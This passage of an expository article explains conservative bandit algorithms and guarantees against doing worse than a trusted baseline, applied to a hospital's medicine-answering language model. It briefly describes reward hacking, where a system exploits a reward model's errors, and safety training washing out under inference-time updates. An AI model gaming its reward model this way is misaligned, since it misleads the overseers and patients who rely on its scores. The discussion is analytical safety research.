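# Guaranteeing no worse than a safe baseline while a model adapts at inference time

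## What does it mean to adapt without doing worse than a baseline?

Conservative exploration is a branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trying alternatives while in use, with a proven limit on how far it falls below a trusted way of acting. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) poses the problem for a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Language models now raise the same problem, because their behaviour can keep changing after release. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes large models that increasingly learn from prompts, tool calls and streaming data at inference time, meaning while people are using them.

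### A medical model and its trusted version

Suppose a hospital runs a language model that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The current version has answered tens of thousands of questions, clinicians have checked a large sample of the answers, and the hospital trusts it. The hospital's engineers have built three new versions, one of which asks a follow-up question before it answers. They suspect that at least one is better than the current version, but they can only find out by letting patients use them.

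Regulators mostly forbid this kind of free experiment. According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), medical devices with machine learning are generally "locked" once they reach the market, and any later change needs controlled validation and regulatory assessment. China does not allow a device to learn during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer agree in advance on a set of changes and how to test them.

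Freezing a model also carries risk, because its accuracy can drop when its inputs change. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. Its accuracy dropped when COVID-19 changed inputs such as breathing rate and how patients arrived. An update might have restored the accuracy or reduced it further. Every guarantee that compares a system with its predecessor is limited for the same reason, because if the trusted version gets worse, a system that only matches it gets worse too.

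A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The *baseline policy* is the hospital's current version, which the engineers compare with the adapting system and which that system can always fall back to. The *base model* is the unmodified language model whose answers some method selects or steers. It may also be the baseline policy, but the two can differ, since the hospital might trust the base model only with a filter added.

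A *reward* is a number that measures how well an action turned out. Here a clinician gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and useful, and 0 if not. Suppose the baseline averages 0.80 and the new versions would average 0.86, 0.75 and 0.50, though nobody knows this yet.

Each patient sees one answer, so each mark is evidence about one version only. Repeated choice with feedback only on the option chosen is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, and the options are its "arms". The usual yardstick is *regret*, the total performance lost compared with always making the best available choice. If μ* is the best average reward and μ(s) the average reward of the version served at question s, regret after n questions is

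n · μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(n)].

Over 10,000 questions, a hospital that never leaves its baseline has a regret of 600, because it gives up 0.06 on each question. One that splits the questions evenly among all four versions has a regret of 1,325, so naive testing is worse than not learning. But the baseline's regret grows in proportion to the number of questions, while that of a good bandit algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number, or more slowly.

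The learner has to act on averages from small samples, which can mislead. A *confidence interval* is a range around the observed average that should contain the true one. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for checking the data once. A bandit algorithm checks after every question, and over thousands of checks such an interval will more likely than not miss the true average at least once. Wu and colleagues therefore use wider intervals that all hold at once, for every version and every round, except with a small probability δ. With three new versions and δ = 0.05, after 100 trials of a version, their simplest formula gives an interval a little over twice as wide as the single-check interval from the same inequality. The baseline usually needs no such interval. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats it as the company's existing strategy, which has run long enough that its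 average reward is known.

### What "no worse" can mean

The constraint in Wu and colleagues' paper is a useful reference point:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every t up to n.

Here μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the *tolerated shortfall*, the fraction of the baseline's performance that the learner may lose. The left side minus the right is the *budget*, which conservative algorithms build up by playing the baseline and use for trials. With α = 0.1, the hospital's system must average at least 0.72 from the first question through any later one. Almost every part of this inequality can be changed, and each change alters what the hospital can promise.

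Setting α, the allowed shortfall, to zero bars the learner from trying almost anything, since an untested version might always be slightly worse. A very small α is little better. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total shortfall available for exploration stays constant however long the system runs. Medical statisticians have long accepted a nonzero margin too. They use "non-inferiority" trials to test whether a new drug is worse than the old one by no more than a set amount. Afdideh and colleagues apply such a margin to retrained models that predict sepsis. In one of their test runs, sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) was 0.702, against a fixed reference of 0.723. The drop exceeded their illustrative tolerance of 0.015, so the update went to clinical review, although sensitivity was still above the hard floor of 0.66.

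It matters that the reference in that test stayed fixed. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated what happens when each update is compared with the version before it instead. Each proposed update was worse by 0.025 on one of two accuracy measures and better by 0.0125 on the other, with the two alternating. Every update was acceptable because the margin was 0.05. Yet each pair of updates lost 0.0125 on both measures, so eight updates would use up the whole margin, and the ninth would be compared only with the eighth. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Comparing only with the original version doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system that has improved can then lose all its gains without breaking any rule. That policy did badly in a second simulation, where the proposals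 alternately got better and worse. The approval rules that kept bio-creep under control compared each candidate with every version approved so far.

A guarantee in expectation averages over all possible outcomes, so it allows a few disastrous deployments if enough others go well. A high-probability guarantee limits how often the constraint breaks. At δ = 0.05, if 100 hospitals ran the same system independently, we would expect the constraint to break at some point in no more than five of them, though the guarantee doesn't limit how badly. Wu and colleagues convert the high-probability guarantee into one in expectation by setting δ to 1/n and tightening α slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.0999 over 10,000 questions. Both guarantees apply to the average quality of the policies served, not to the outcomes of individual patients.

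The hospital could require the total to meet the constraint only at the end of the year. An older algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, satisfies a constraint of this kind. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, it had low regret because it could explore heavily at the start, when it was violating the every-round constraint. That is the wrong trade for patients, because those who get bad advice in January gain nothing from better advice to others in November. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies a compromise in which someone checks the total at set intervals. Longer intervals leave more room to explore. If the checks may come at any time without warning, the learner must again satisfy the constraint at every step.

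A constraint on total reward, even one that holds at every moment, lets good answers make up for bad ones. In the hospital example, each baseline answer adds 0.08 to the budget and each answer from the 0.50 version subtracts 0.22, so three patients who get the trusted version make up for one who gets the poor one. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) forbids this by requiring the expected reward of every action to be at least (1 − α) times that of the baseline action in the same round. The 0.50 version is then off limits from the start, and the difficulty is recognising it without trying it. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the rule to networks of cooperating learners, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same inequality.

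The rule bounds the *expected* reward of the treatment chosen, and a treatment with a good average still fails some of the people who receive it. The hospital's baseline, for example, gives an unsatisfactory answer one time in five. Moradipari and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that, in a clinical trial, experimenting this way would not harm any single patient's health. AISI makes a related point about online training, whose guarantees bound average regret and so allow individual errors. In a high-stakes setting, a single error may be enough to cause serious harm.

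A constraint on total reward does not rule out an increase in harm. The 0.86 version, for example, might earn its higher average by answering many routine questions well while doubling the rate of dangerous dosage advice, from one answer in 1,000 to two. Constraining harm separately requires a *harm measure*, which assigns a harm value to a response (a clinician's label, a classifier, an AI judge, a recorded outcome). It also requires either a comparison with the baseline's harm or a *risk limit* τ, the highest expected harm that the user declares acceptable. Moradipari and colleagues show that their method extends to a constraint on a second quantity besides reward, provided the learner also gets feedback on it. The guarantee then depends on the quality of that feedback.

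Feng and colleagues warned in 2022 that many results in online learning guarantee that an evolving model beats the original on average, across the whole population and over several years. The model may still do worse than the original for one group of patients, or for everyone in a particular month. A hospital that wants to protect its dialysis patients has to include in the constraint that the model does no worse for them.

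### How a language model adapts in use

So far the hospital has adapted by choosing which version to serve. *Inference-time adaptation* covers any change in a deployed model's behaviour while it is in use. Methods differ in whether anything carries over from one patient to the next.

One method, *best-of-N*, samples several answers to the same prompt and serves the one that looks best. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as widely used. Another method, steering, acts while the model is writing its answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and steering changes the probabilities of the next token, for instance by lowering those that seem to lead towards harmful advice. In their standard forms, both methods apply the same fixed rule to the ten-thousandth patient's prompt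 as to the first, however many complaints have come in between. Neither method explores or has a budget to manage, so a proof must show that the rule itself does not make answers worse.

Learning from user feedback which answer to serve is a bandit problem in the strict sense. The system can change which answers it chooses without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Updating the weights in response to one patient's question, however, can also alter answers to unrelated questions. A known danger is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what the model learned before, possibly including its safety training. AISI observes that guarantees obtained in the original training are moot "if they wash out after a week of user interaction."

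A model can also learn from the text in a conversation without changing its weights. This in-context learning makes it less clear what counts as adaptation. Its effect lasts as long as the text stays in context, and a model with long-term memory may retrieve that text in a later conversation.

### Scores, and distance from the baseline

Best-of-N needs a way to rank the candidates, and no clinician can read sixteen drafts for every question. A *reward model* ranks them instead. It is a learned scorer used as a proxy for the true quality of a response, typically trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Its errors matter more the harder a system selects on its scores. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns high scores by exploiting those errors without producing better answers.

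Whether a method does worse than a baseline also depends on the measure used. Sriraman and Block judge methods by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a method's answers win, while earlier theory used expected true reward. They prove that methods from that earlier work are suboptimal for win rate. In medicine, the two measures can give very different results. A policy whose answers are slightly better than the baseline's in 95 cases out of 100 and dangerous in the other five has a win rate of 95%, but its expected reward can be lower than the baseline's.

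Many guarantees for language models limit how far the new policy can move from the baseline, without measuring quality. There are two standard measures of how far it has moved. The *likelihood ratio* of a response is how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the baseline. The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

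A case with two outcomes shows how the likelihood ratio and the KL divergence differ. Suppose a hospital's baseline is its base model, which answers a certain prompt well with probability 0.9 and badly with probability 0.1. The hospital switches to best-of-2 with a reward model that scores the bad answer higher on this prompt. The system now returns a bad answer unless both samples are good, so the probability of a bad answer rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The likelihood ratio is 0.19/0.1 = 1.9 for the bad answer and 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 for the good one. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.19 · ln 1.9 + 0.81 · ln 0.9, or about 0.037.

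Now suppose the bad answer is rare, one in 1,000, and we take the best of 20 with the same faulty scorer. Its probability rises to nearly 2%, a likelihood ratio of almost 20. The KL divergence is about 0.041, nearly the same as for the switch to best-of-2, which only roughly doubles the rate of bad answers. A *ratio cap* β is an upper limit on the likelihood ratio of every response, so β = 2 permits the switch to best-of-2 but rules out the best-of-20.

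## How can a learner explore and never fall far below its baseline?

A learner can stay close to its baseline by exploring only when it has collected enough reward to stay above the required minimum, even if the trial gives the worst result that the evidence so far allows. Wu and colleagues built this rule into an algorithm, Conservative UCB, and proved that it satisfies the constraint at every round. They also proved that no algorithm can provide the same protection with much less regret.

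### The budget

The learner's total expected reward must stay on or above a line that rises by (1 − α)μ₀ per round, where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward. The budget is the distance between that total and the line. Playing the baseline for a round adds αμ₀ to the budget. Playing another option with average reward μ changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ₀, so an option that is worse than the baseline by less than αμ₀ still adds to it.

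Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The line then rises by 0.45 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option may earn nothing, so one trial could reduce the budget by 0.45. The learner can build up that much in nine baseline rounds and make its first trial in round ten. In general, a trial of an unknown option requires (1 − α)/α baseline rounds, which is 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01.

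So far this is no better than an A/B test on 10% of the traffic, which Wu and colleagues describe as standard practice at internet companies. It becomes better once the results show that an option earns some reward, because each further trial of that option then risks a smaller loss against the baseline.

### The algorithm

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The ordinary UCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each option's average reward and always plays the option whose interval has the highest upper end. That option has either done well or had few trials, so the rule both exploits and explores. Conservative UCB adds a check. In each round it does the following:

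1. For each of the K alternatives to the baseline, it computes the interval: the observed average plus or minus √(ψ(s)/s), where s is the number of trials so far. The simplest choice is ψ(s) = 2 · ln(Ks³/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of failure.
2. It finds the option with the highest upper end, the optimistic choice.
3. It computes the lowest plausible budget if it plays that option. It values every past trial, and the proposed one, at the lower end of that option's current interval (or at zero if the lower end is negative). It values baseline rounds at μ₀ and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
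4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the optimistic choice. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The third step uses new evidence to update the value of old trials. If an option has been tried 200 times, a rise in its lower end from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 2 to the lowest plausible budget, as much as 40 baseline rounds would. Wu and colleagues also suggest changing the last step to fall back on the option with the highest lower end instead of the baseline. This variant does better in practice, but they argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

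### Why the constraint holds

If every interval contains the true average in every round, the budget never becomes negative. It starts at zero, and playing the baseline raises it by αμ₀, so a nonnegative budget stays nonnegative in those rounds. The learner plays anything else only when the lowest plausible budget is at least zero. The true budget is at least as large, because each true average is at or above the lower end of its interval.

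The last step is to show that all the intervals are correct at once with high probability. Wu and colleagues assume that the noise in the rewards is no more extreme than that of a normal distribution with variance 1, which covers any reward between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that a given option's interval is wrong after s trials to 2δ/(Ks³). The s³ keeps the sum of these bounds over all options and all s finite, but the sum is about 2.4δ, so a strict proof of the 1 − δ guarantee needs 3K in place of K inside the logarithm.

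The argument holds however the learner picks the option it wants to try, provided the intervals are valid. In later work, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* applies the same constraint when the best option depends on the situation, and *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies it when the learner sees only comparisons between options.

### What conservatism costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Conservative UCB after n rounds is at most of order

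√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L = ψ(n), which grows like the logarithm of n. UCB pays the square-root term even without a constraint. The other term is the cost of conservatism. It is inversely proportional to αμ₀, the amount that one baseline round adds to the budget, so halving α doubles it.

The proof of this term counts the baseline rounds. Consider the last round in which the learner fell back on the baseline. The check had just failed, so the savings from all earlier baseline rounds were smaller than the apparent cost of the trials. For an option with average μ and s trials, the apparent cost is at most

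s · ((1 − α)μ₀ − μ) + √(L · s).

If the option is worse than the line, the first part grows with every trial, but UCB stops choosing the option after about 4L/Δ² trials, where Δ is its gap to the best option. This keeps the loss below about 6L/Δ. If the option is better than the line, the first part is negative and eventually outweighs the square root. For an option worth 0.6 in the example, the apparent loss is √(Ls) − 0.15s, which never exceeds L/0.6. Even a good option therefore uses up budget until the learner has enough evidence that it is good. In both cases, the total loss and the number of baseline rounds are finite and grow only with L.

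Those rounds only add to regret if the baseline is worse than the best option. Wu and colleagues' more detailed bound gives the cost of conservatism as roughly

(6L/(αμ₀)) · Σ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ),

where Δ₀ is the baseline's gap to the best option, Δᵢ is that of alternative i, and the sum runs over the alternatives. Suppose there are four, one of them 0.01 better than the baseline and the other three 0.3 worse than the best. The sum is then 1.1, when it could be as high as 7. A strict constraint is therefore cheap when the baseline is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly bad.

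BudgetFirst, the simple method that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, plays the baseline until the budget covers the worst regret that UCB could have over the whole horizon, then runs UCB without further checks. The baseline phase lasts about R/(αμ₀) rounds, where R is that worst-case regret, of order √(Kn) up to logarithmic factors. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example, while Conservative UCB only adds a term. When n grows from 10,000 to a million, √n grows tenfold and ln n grows by about 50%, so the advantage of Conservative UCB increases with n.

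*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem with BudgetFirst is that it saves far too much, not that it saves first. It reserves enough to cover all the regret of n rounds, but a learner that explores well soon starts earning more than the constraint requires. After m exploring rounds, the shortfall is at most about C√m − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)m, where C is of order √K. This bound peaks at C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) and then falls, however large n is.

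In an example with n = 10,000, K = 4, δ = 1/n and a best option worth 0.6, BudgetFirst would need about 13,500 baseline rounds if the unknown constant in UCB's regret bound is set to 1. That is more than the whole horizon, so it would never explore. The calculation by Yang and colleagues gives about 1,500 rounds. But this saving plan requires knowing Δ₀, which means knowing in advance how good the best option is. Conservative UCB doesn't need that. Yang and colleagues also give an algorithm that works without knowing Δ₀, by checking lower bounds as it goes, and prove that its regret has the same order as the saving plan's.

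### The lower bound

Wu and colleagues prove that, for fixed α, μ₀ and n (within mild limits), any algorithm that satisfies the constraint has regret at least

max( K/(51.5 · αμ₀), √(Kn)/7.2 )

on some set of options. Apart from constants and logarithms, this matches Conservative UCB.

An example with a stricter α shows why. Let α = 0.001, μ₀ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, so the learner may lose 5 in total. Suppose each of four alternatives is worth either 0.3 or 0.7. With noise of variance 1, telling these values apart takes at least about six trials per option. If all four are bad, each trial loses 0.2, so 25 trials use up the allowance. A learner that tests any less may miss an option that is 0.2 better and forgo 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. The full proof is more careful and guarantees only that regret is at least about 155, but this bound grows with K/(αμ₀) for the same reason.

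The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so even a hospital that checks the total just once a year can't improve the order of its worst-case regret, though it may do much better in practice. At moderate α the square-root term is larger, and with these values of n, K and μ₀, the constraint raises this lower bound only when α is below about 0.006.

Yang and colleagues refine the first term from K/(αμ₀) to KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), which multiplies it by Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀). This factor is close to 1 in the hard cases behind Wu and colleagues' bound and close to zero when the baseline is nearly optimal. For the hospital, with a baseline at 0.80, a best version at 0.86 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.43.

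### When almost no shortfall is allowed

At α = 0, playing the baseline adds nothing to the budget, so the budget never reaches the μ₀ that the learner might lose by trying an untested option. Conservative UCB therefore plays the baseline forever.

If α = 1/n and n = 10,000, the learner must play the baseline for 9,999 rounds before it can try another action, so its only trial comes in the last round, when the result is no longer useful. If α shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n (0.01 over 10,000 rounds), the extra regret from being conservative grows like √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is no faster than UCB's ordinary regret.

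The K/(αμ₀) term is not specific to Conservative UCB. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) proved that if an algorithm's worst-case regret relative to one option is at most B, its worst-case regret relative to some other option is at least of order nK/B. The conservative constraint allows a loss of B = αμ₀n relative to the baseline, so this lower bound is of order K/(αμ₀). If B is constant, the regret relative to every other option can grow in proportion to n.

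Lattimore's result applies to a baseline that always plays the same option. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this result by using a baseline that chooses at random and gives every option at least probability p > 0. Its algorithm has an expected total loss of at most 1 relative to the baseline, and its regret relative to the best option is of order √n/p, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not assume that an option's average reward stays the same.

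The algorithm mixes the baseline with a learner, giving the learner very little weight at first. When the evidence shows the baseline is doing poorly compared with the best option, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and starts a new phase. By the algorithm's estimates, the first phase ends with a gain over the baseline of at least 1, the next with at least 2, then 4, and so on. The fourth phase can lose at most 8, and the first three have already gained at least 7, so the net loss is at most 1.

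Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, remove the need to know n in advance, but the loss to the baseline may grow like the logarithm of n. They extend the method to choices with several parts, such as a route made of road segments, where the baseline only has to use every part sometimes. They show that without this condition, keeping the loss to the baseline logarithmic can force a regret of order n/log n relative to the best choice. Both guarantees hold in expectation at a fixed round, which is weaker than Wu and colleagues' high-probability guarantee for all rounds at once.

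A random baseline doesn't avoid the loss from exploring either. Suppose the hospital's baseline already sends 2% of questions to each of the three new versions. Its average reward is then 0.7942 instead of 0.80, so by choosing this baseline the hospital has accepted a loss of 58 in total reward over 10,000 questions.

A user may also prefer a fixed total allowance for falling below the baseline, rather than a percentage. *SHPRR* (2026) sets such an allowance for a learner whose only aim is to identify the best new option. A reward below the baseline's average reduces the allowance by the difference, and a reward above that average refills it.

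### Unknown baselines and unpredictable rewards

If the learner doesn't know μ₀, it has to estimate the line as well as its own total. Wu and colleagues collect everything that involves μ₀ into one term, (T₀ − (1 − α)t) · μ₀, where T₀ is the number of baseline rounds so far. When T₀ is less than (1 − α)t, a higher μ₀ makes the budget smaller, so the algorithm uses the upper end of the baseline's interval. When T₀ is at least (1 − α)t, the baseline rounds alone satisfy the constraint for any μ₀, because no option has a negative average. The regret bound keeps the same order, and the 6 in the detailed formula becomes a 7.

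A cruder method that bounds the candidate and the baseline separately can count the same uncertainty twice. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, illustrates this with two identical options. Suppose the interval for both is 0.4 to 0.6 and α = 0.1. Subtracting 90% of the baseline's upper end from the candidate's lower end gives 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14, so the check treats the trial as a loss. But the two have the same true value, so the trial must add at least 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

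Cheng tested a joint bound in simulations where the options' rewards depend on shared features, with 200 rounds per run, 256 runs and α = 0.05. With varied historical data, the learner fell back to the baseline in 88.2% of rounds under separate bounds and 19.4% under the joint bound. Revaluing past choices jointly as new data came in reduced this to 0.5%. When the history covered only the baseline, the joint bound alone reduced the figure only from 94.1% to 91.8%, while revaluing reduced it to 12.1%. The improvement depends on options sharing features, so that a trial of one also provides evidence about others.

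Wu and colleagues also study *adversarial* rewards, where an opponent who knows the algorithm may set the rewards but cannot predict its random choices. An option's past average then doesn't predict its next reward, so confidence intervals don't help. Their algorithm adds up the rewards received so far and counts the next one as zero. If the total would still be above the required minimum, it uses a standard adversarial bandit algorithm to choose the next option. Otherwise it plays the baseline. Wu and colleagues assume that the baseline's reward is always exactly μ₀, so the constraint holds with certainty.

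The added regret is higher, of order K/(αμ₀)² apart from logarithms. The proof counts every round as lost until the slack built up by playing the baseline, αμ₀t, would exceed the learner's worst-case regret, which grows like √(Kt). This happens at about t = K/(αμ₀)². In the example, the added regret is 400K instead of 20K. Wu and colleagues left open whether the problem is that much harder or a better algorithm or proof would lower the bound.

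### Simulations, and why the algorithm is too cautious

Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with average reward 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. They averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point. In one experiment they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. In the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon.

Conservative UCB's regret rose above UCB's as α approached zero, but at α = 0.1 its average regret per round was eventually almost as low as UCB's. Not knowing μ₀ made little difference. BudgetFirst had to build up a large budget before it could explore. Unbalanced MOSS, from Lattimore's paper, had low regret but broke the constraint early on. It subtracts a fixed amount from each option's upper bound. At α = 0.1, Wu and colleagues' settings make this amount 0.028 for the alternatives and 0.014 for the baseline. This favours the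 baseline slightly, but the algorithm doesn't track the running total.

This can take a long time. One example uses these five options with α = 0.1, n = 10,000, δ = 1/n and the simplest interval formula, and assumes that every observed average equals the true one. The lower end of the best option's interval stays at zero until its 142nd trial, around round 3,600. Until then, only one round in ten is a trial. By round 10,000 the learner has played the baseline about 8,500 times, and its regret is about 990, compared with 1,000 if it had never explored. Wu and colleagues recommend a narrower interval in practice, which shortens this phase.

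Most of the delay comes from loose lower bounds, not from the constraint itself. Garcelon and colleagues simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget, and its regret was almost the same as UCB's. In the five-option example, one trial of each alternative leaves the true budget unchanged, because the good one adds 0.15 and the three others subtract 0.05 each.

Garcelon and colleagues add up the rewards actually received and subtract one margin for the noise in the whole sum, instead of a separate margin for each option. They also let the learner choose the most promising option among those that pass the check. Conservative UCB limits the learner to the optimistic choice or the baseline, even if a third option is both safe and informative. The worst-case regret bound doesn't improve, but their algorithm outperformed earlier ones in their experiments.

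Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, drop confidence intervals from the check. Their GenCB algorithm adds up the rewards received and assumes the next trial will give zero reward, as Wu and colleagues do for adversarial rewards. In the example, a trial with a reward of 1 then adds 0.55 to the budget, enough for another trial immediately. Du and colleagues prove that the expected extra regret from being conservative doesn't grow with n. In simulations with 24 to 144 options and a baseline at 0.7, GenCB had much lower regret than Conservative UCB, which played the baseline more often than it needed to.

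GenCB's guarantee also looks stronger because it covers the rewards actually received and holds with certainty, but it requires a baseline with a fixed reward, like a bank deposit, or one whose reward always stays within a known range above zero. The hospital's baseline does not qualify because its first answer has a one in five chance of being unsatisfactory. The total reward would then be 0, below the required 0.72, before the learner has tried anything new.

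## Does the guarantee protect each decision or only the running total?

Conservative UCB assumes each option has a single average reward, but the best answer for a patient depends on the question and on the patient. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* extends the budget to this case with CLUCB (conservative linear UCB). It still protects only the running total, so good answers for some patients can offset bad answers for others. Other algorithms apply the guarantee to every decision. Most blend a little of an untested action into a trusted one, which may work for drug doses but not for written answers.

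### Learning when every question is different

CLUCB describes each pair of situation and action with d numbers, called features. The hospital's features might record the patient's age and kidney function, and whether the answer names a dose. The algorithm assumes that expected reward is linear in the features, i.e. a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every patient, so the reward for answering one patient helps estimate the rewards for answering others.

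In each round, CLUCB does the following:

1. It estimates the weights from its past trials and forms a confidence set around the estimate. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with many trials and wide in directions with few. It contains the true weights in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. It finds the optimistic action, the one that would earn the most under the most favourable weights in the set.
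3. It searches the set for the weights that give its past trials and the proposed one the lowest total reward. To this total it adds the known rewards of its baseline rounds.
4. If the result is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned over all rounds so far, it plays the optimistic action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The constraint holds for the same reason as under Conservative UCB, but CLUCB uses a worst-case estimate for all trials together, with one set of weights, rather than a separate one for each option.

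A hospital may know its baseline's average reward precisely but know little about the weights, because its records cover only the kinds of answer the baseline gives. If the baseline never names a dose, the records contain no evidence on whether naming one helps.

The cost of being conservative does not grow with the number of rounds. As with Conservative UCB, the proof starts from the last round in which the learner fell back on the baseline. Suppose that by then it had played the baseline n times and proposed m trials, including the one it had just rejected. Leaving out logarithms, the proof shows that

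α · r · n ≤ C√m − (Δ + αr) · m,

where r is the baseline's lowest expected reward in any situation, Δ is its smallest gap to the best action, and C is proportional to d. The √m term covers the total estimation error, which grows slowly because each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar ones. The other term grows faster. Without estimation error, each trial would beat the baseline by at least Δ, and each round also adds at least αr to the permitted loss.

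The right side therefore never exceeds C²/(4(Δ + αr)). With r = 0.5, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0, CLUCB plays the baseline at most about 100 · C² times, however long the system runs. Wu and colleagues' bound for Conservative UCB grows with the logarithm of the horizon. CLUCB's bound also grows with n if the hospital sets δ to 1/n to get a guarantee in expectation, because C contains the logarithm of 1/δ.

In simulations with 100 actions and four features, the baseline was the tenth-best action. CLUCB satisfied the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds at every α tested. Ordinary linear UCB violated it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

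Garcelon and colleagues base the safety check on rewards actually received and choose among all the options that pass it. Both changes also apply here. CLUCB's safety margin for m past trials grows like √(dm) because it depends on d uncertain weights. A check based on received rewards depends on the weights only for the proposed action. The noise in the sum of those rewards grows only like √m, so with 100 features the margin could be about ten times smaller.

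Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 random problems of each kind and reported the one where their method gained least. With ten options and no features, the new check reduced regret by 43%, the wider choice by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. With 30 actions and 100 features, the wider choice alone achieved the full 38% reduction, although in theory the new check should help most when there are many features. On a dataset of joke ratings, with α = 0.01, their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

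### What a running total permits

Suppose again that μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. After 900 baseline answers the budget is 45, and each worthless answer uses 0.45 of it, so the system may give 100 worthless answers in a row. A sensible learner would stop earlier, but the constraint does not require it to.

The constraint loosens further as the system finds better answers. Once it has found an answer worth 0.6, each use of it adds 0.15 to the budget, so 300 uses allow another 100 worthless answers. If someone checks the total only at set intervals, the system can also use budget it hasn't yet built up. Garcelon and colleagues' version for this case counts in advance what it would gain by playing the baseline until the next check. With a check after every 100 questions, the first ten patients could all get worthless answers, as long as the other 90 get the baseline.

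The losses can also fall on one group. If one patient in ten is on dialysis, the guarantee allows the system to give every dialysis patient a worthless answer indefinitely while everyone else gets the baseline, because the average score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, compared CLUCB with their own algorithm, which checks each decision. They required every action to have at least 80% of the baseline's expected reward. CLUCB, which was not designed for this, chose actions below that level early in learning. Their algorithm never did so in 250 runs, but its regret grew faster at first.

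### Can good service to one person offset harm to another?

Whether a guarantee on the running total is acceptable depends on who bears the losses. For the company in Wu and colleagues' example, the gains and losses go to the same owner. Someone who asks for 40 jokes may also think the good ones make up for a bad one. In a hospital, however, the gains and losses fall on different people.

Khezeli and Bitar argue that it is clearly unethical to prescribe a treatment that may make a patient's health worse. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any treatment, including the baseline. A more workable version is that no patient should be given a treatment expected to be noticeably worse for them than the baseline in order to benefit others.

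There is a reasonable case for some offsetting if bad answers fall at random. Every patient then faces the same small risk before asking, which many might accept, and everyone who comes back later benefits from what the system has learned. The case is much weaker when the losses fall on patients the hospital could have identified in advance, such as those on dialysis, or on the earliest patients, who may never return, because they take the risk for other people's benefit.

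Adding up rewards also lets good answers offset bad ones, at a rate that depends on the reward scale. With α = 0.1, a scale from 0 to 1 and a baseline of 0.5, nine baseline answers offset one worthless answer, so 10% of answers can be worthless. If the hospital scores the same answers from 1 to 2, the baseline becomes 1.5 and the same α allows 30% to be worthless. If a useless answer and one that causes an overdose both score 0, the constraint treats them as equally bad.

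### Holding every decision to the standard

Under a stage-wise constraint, every action must meet the (1 − α) standard in its own situation, so the running total meets it too.

Khezeli and Bitar let each decision have its own probability of failure. If this were always 0.05, as many as 500 of 10,000 decisions could be expected to fall below the standard. To guarantee the running total for all rounds at once, they make the failure probability in round t shrink in proportion to 1/t², so that the probabilities for all rounds add up to less than δ.

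A stage-wise learner cannot save up for a risky trial, so it has to explore in steps that are small enough to be safe whatever their result. Moradipari and colleagues, building on Khezeli and Bitar, treat each action as a feature vector and play the blend

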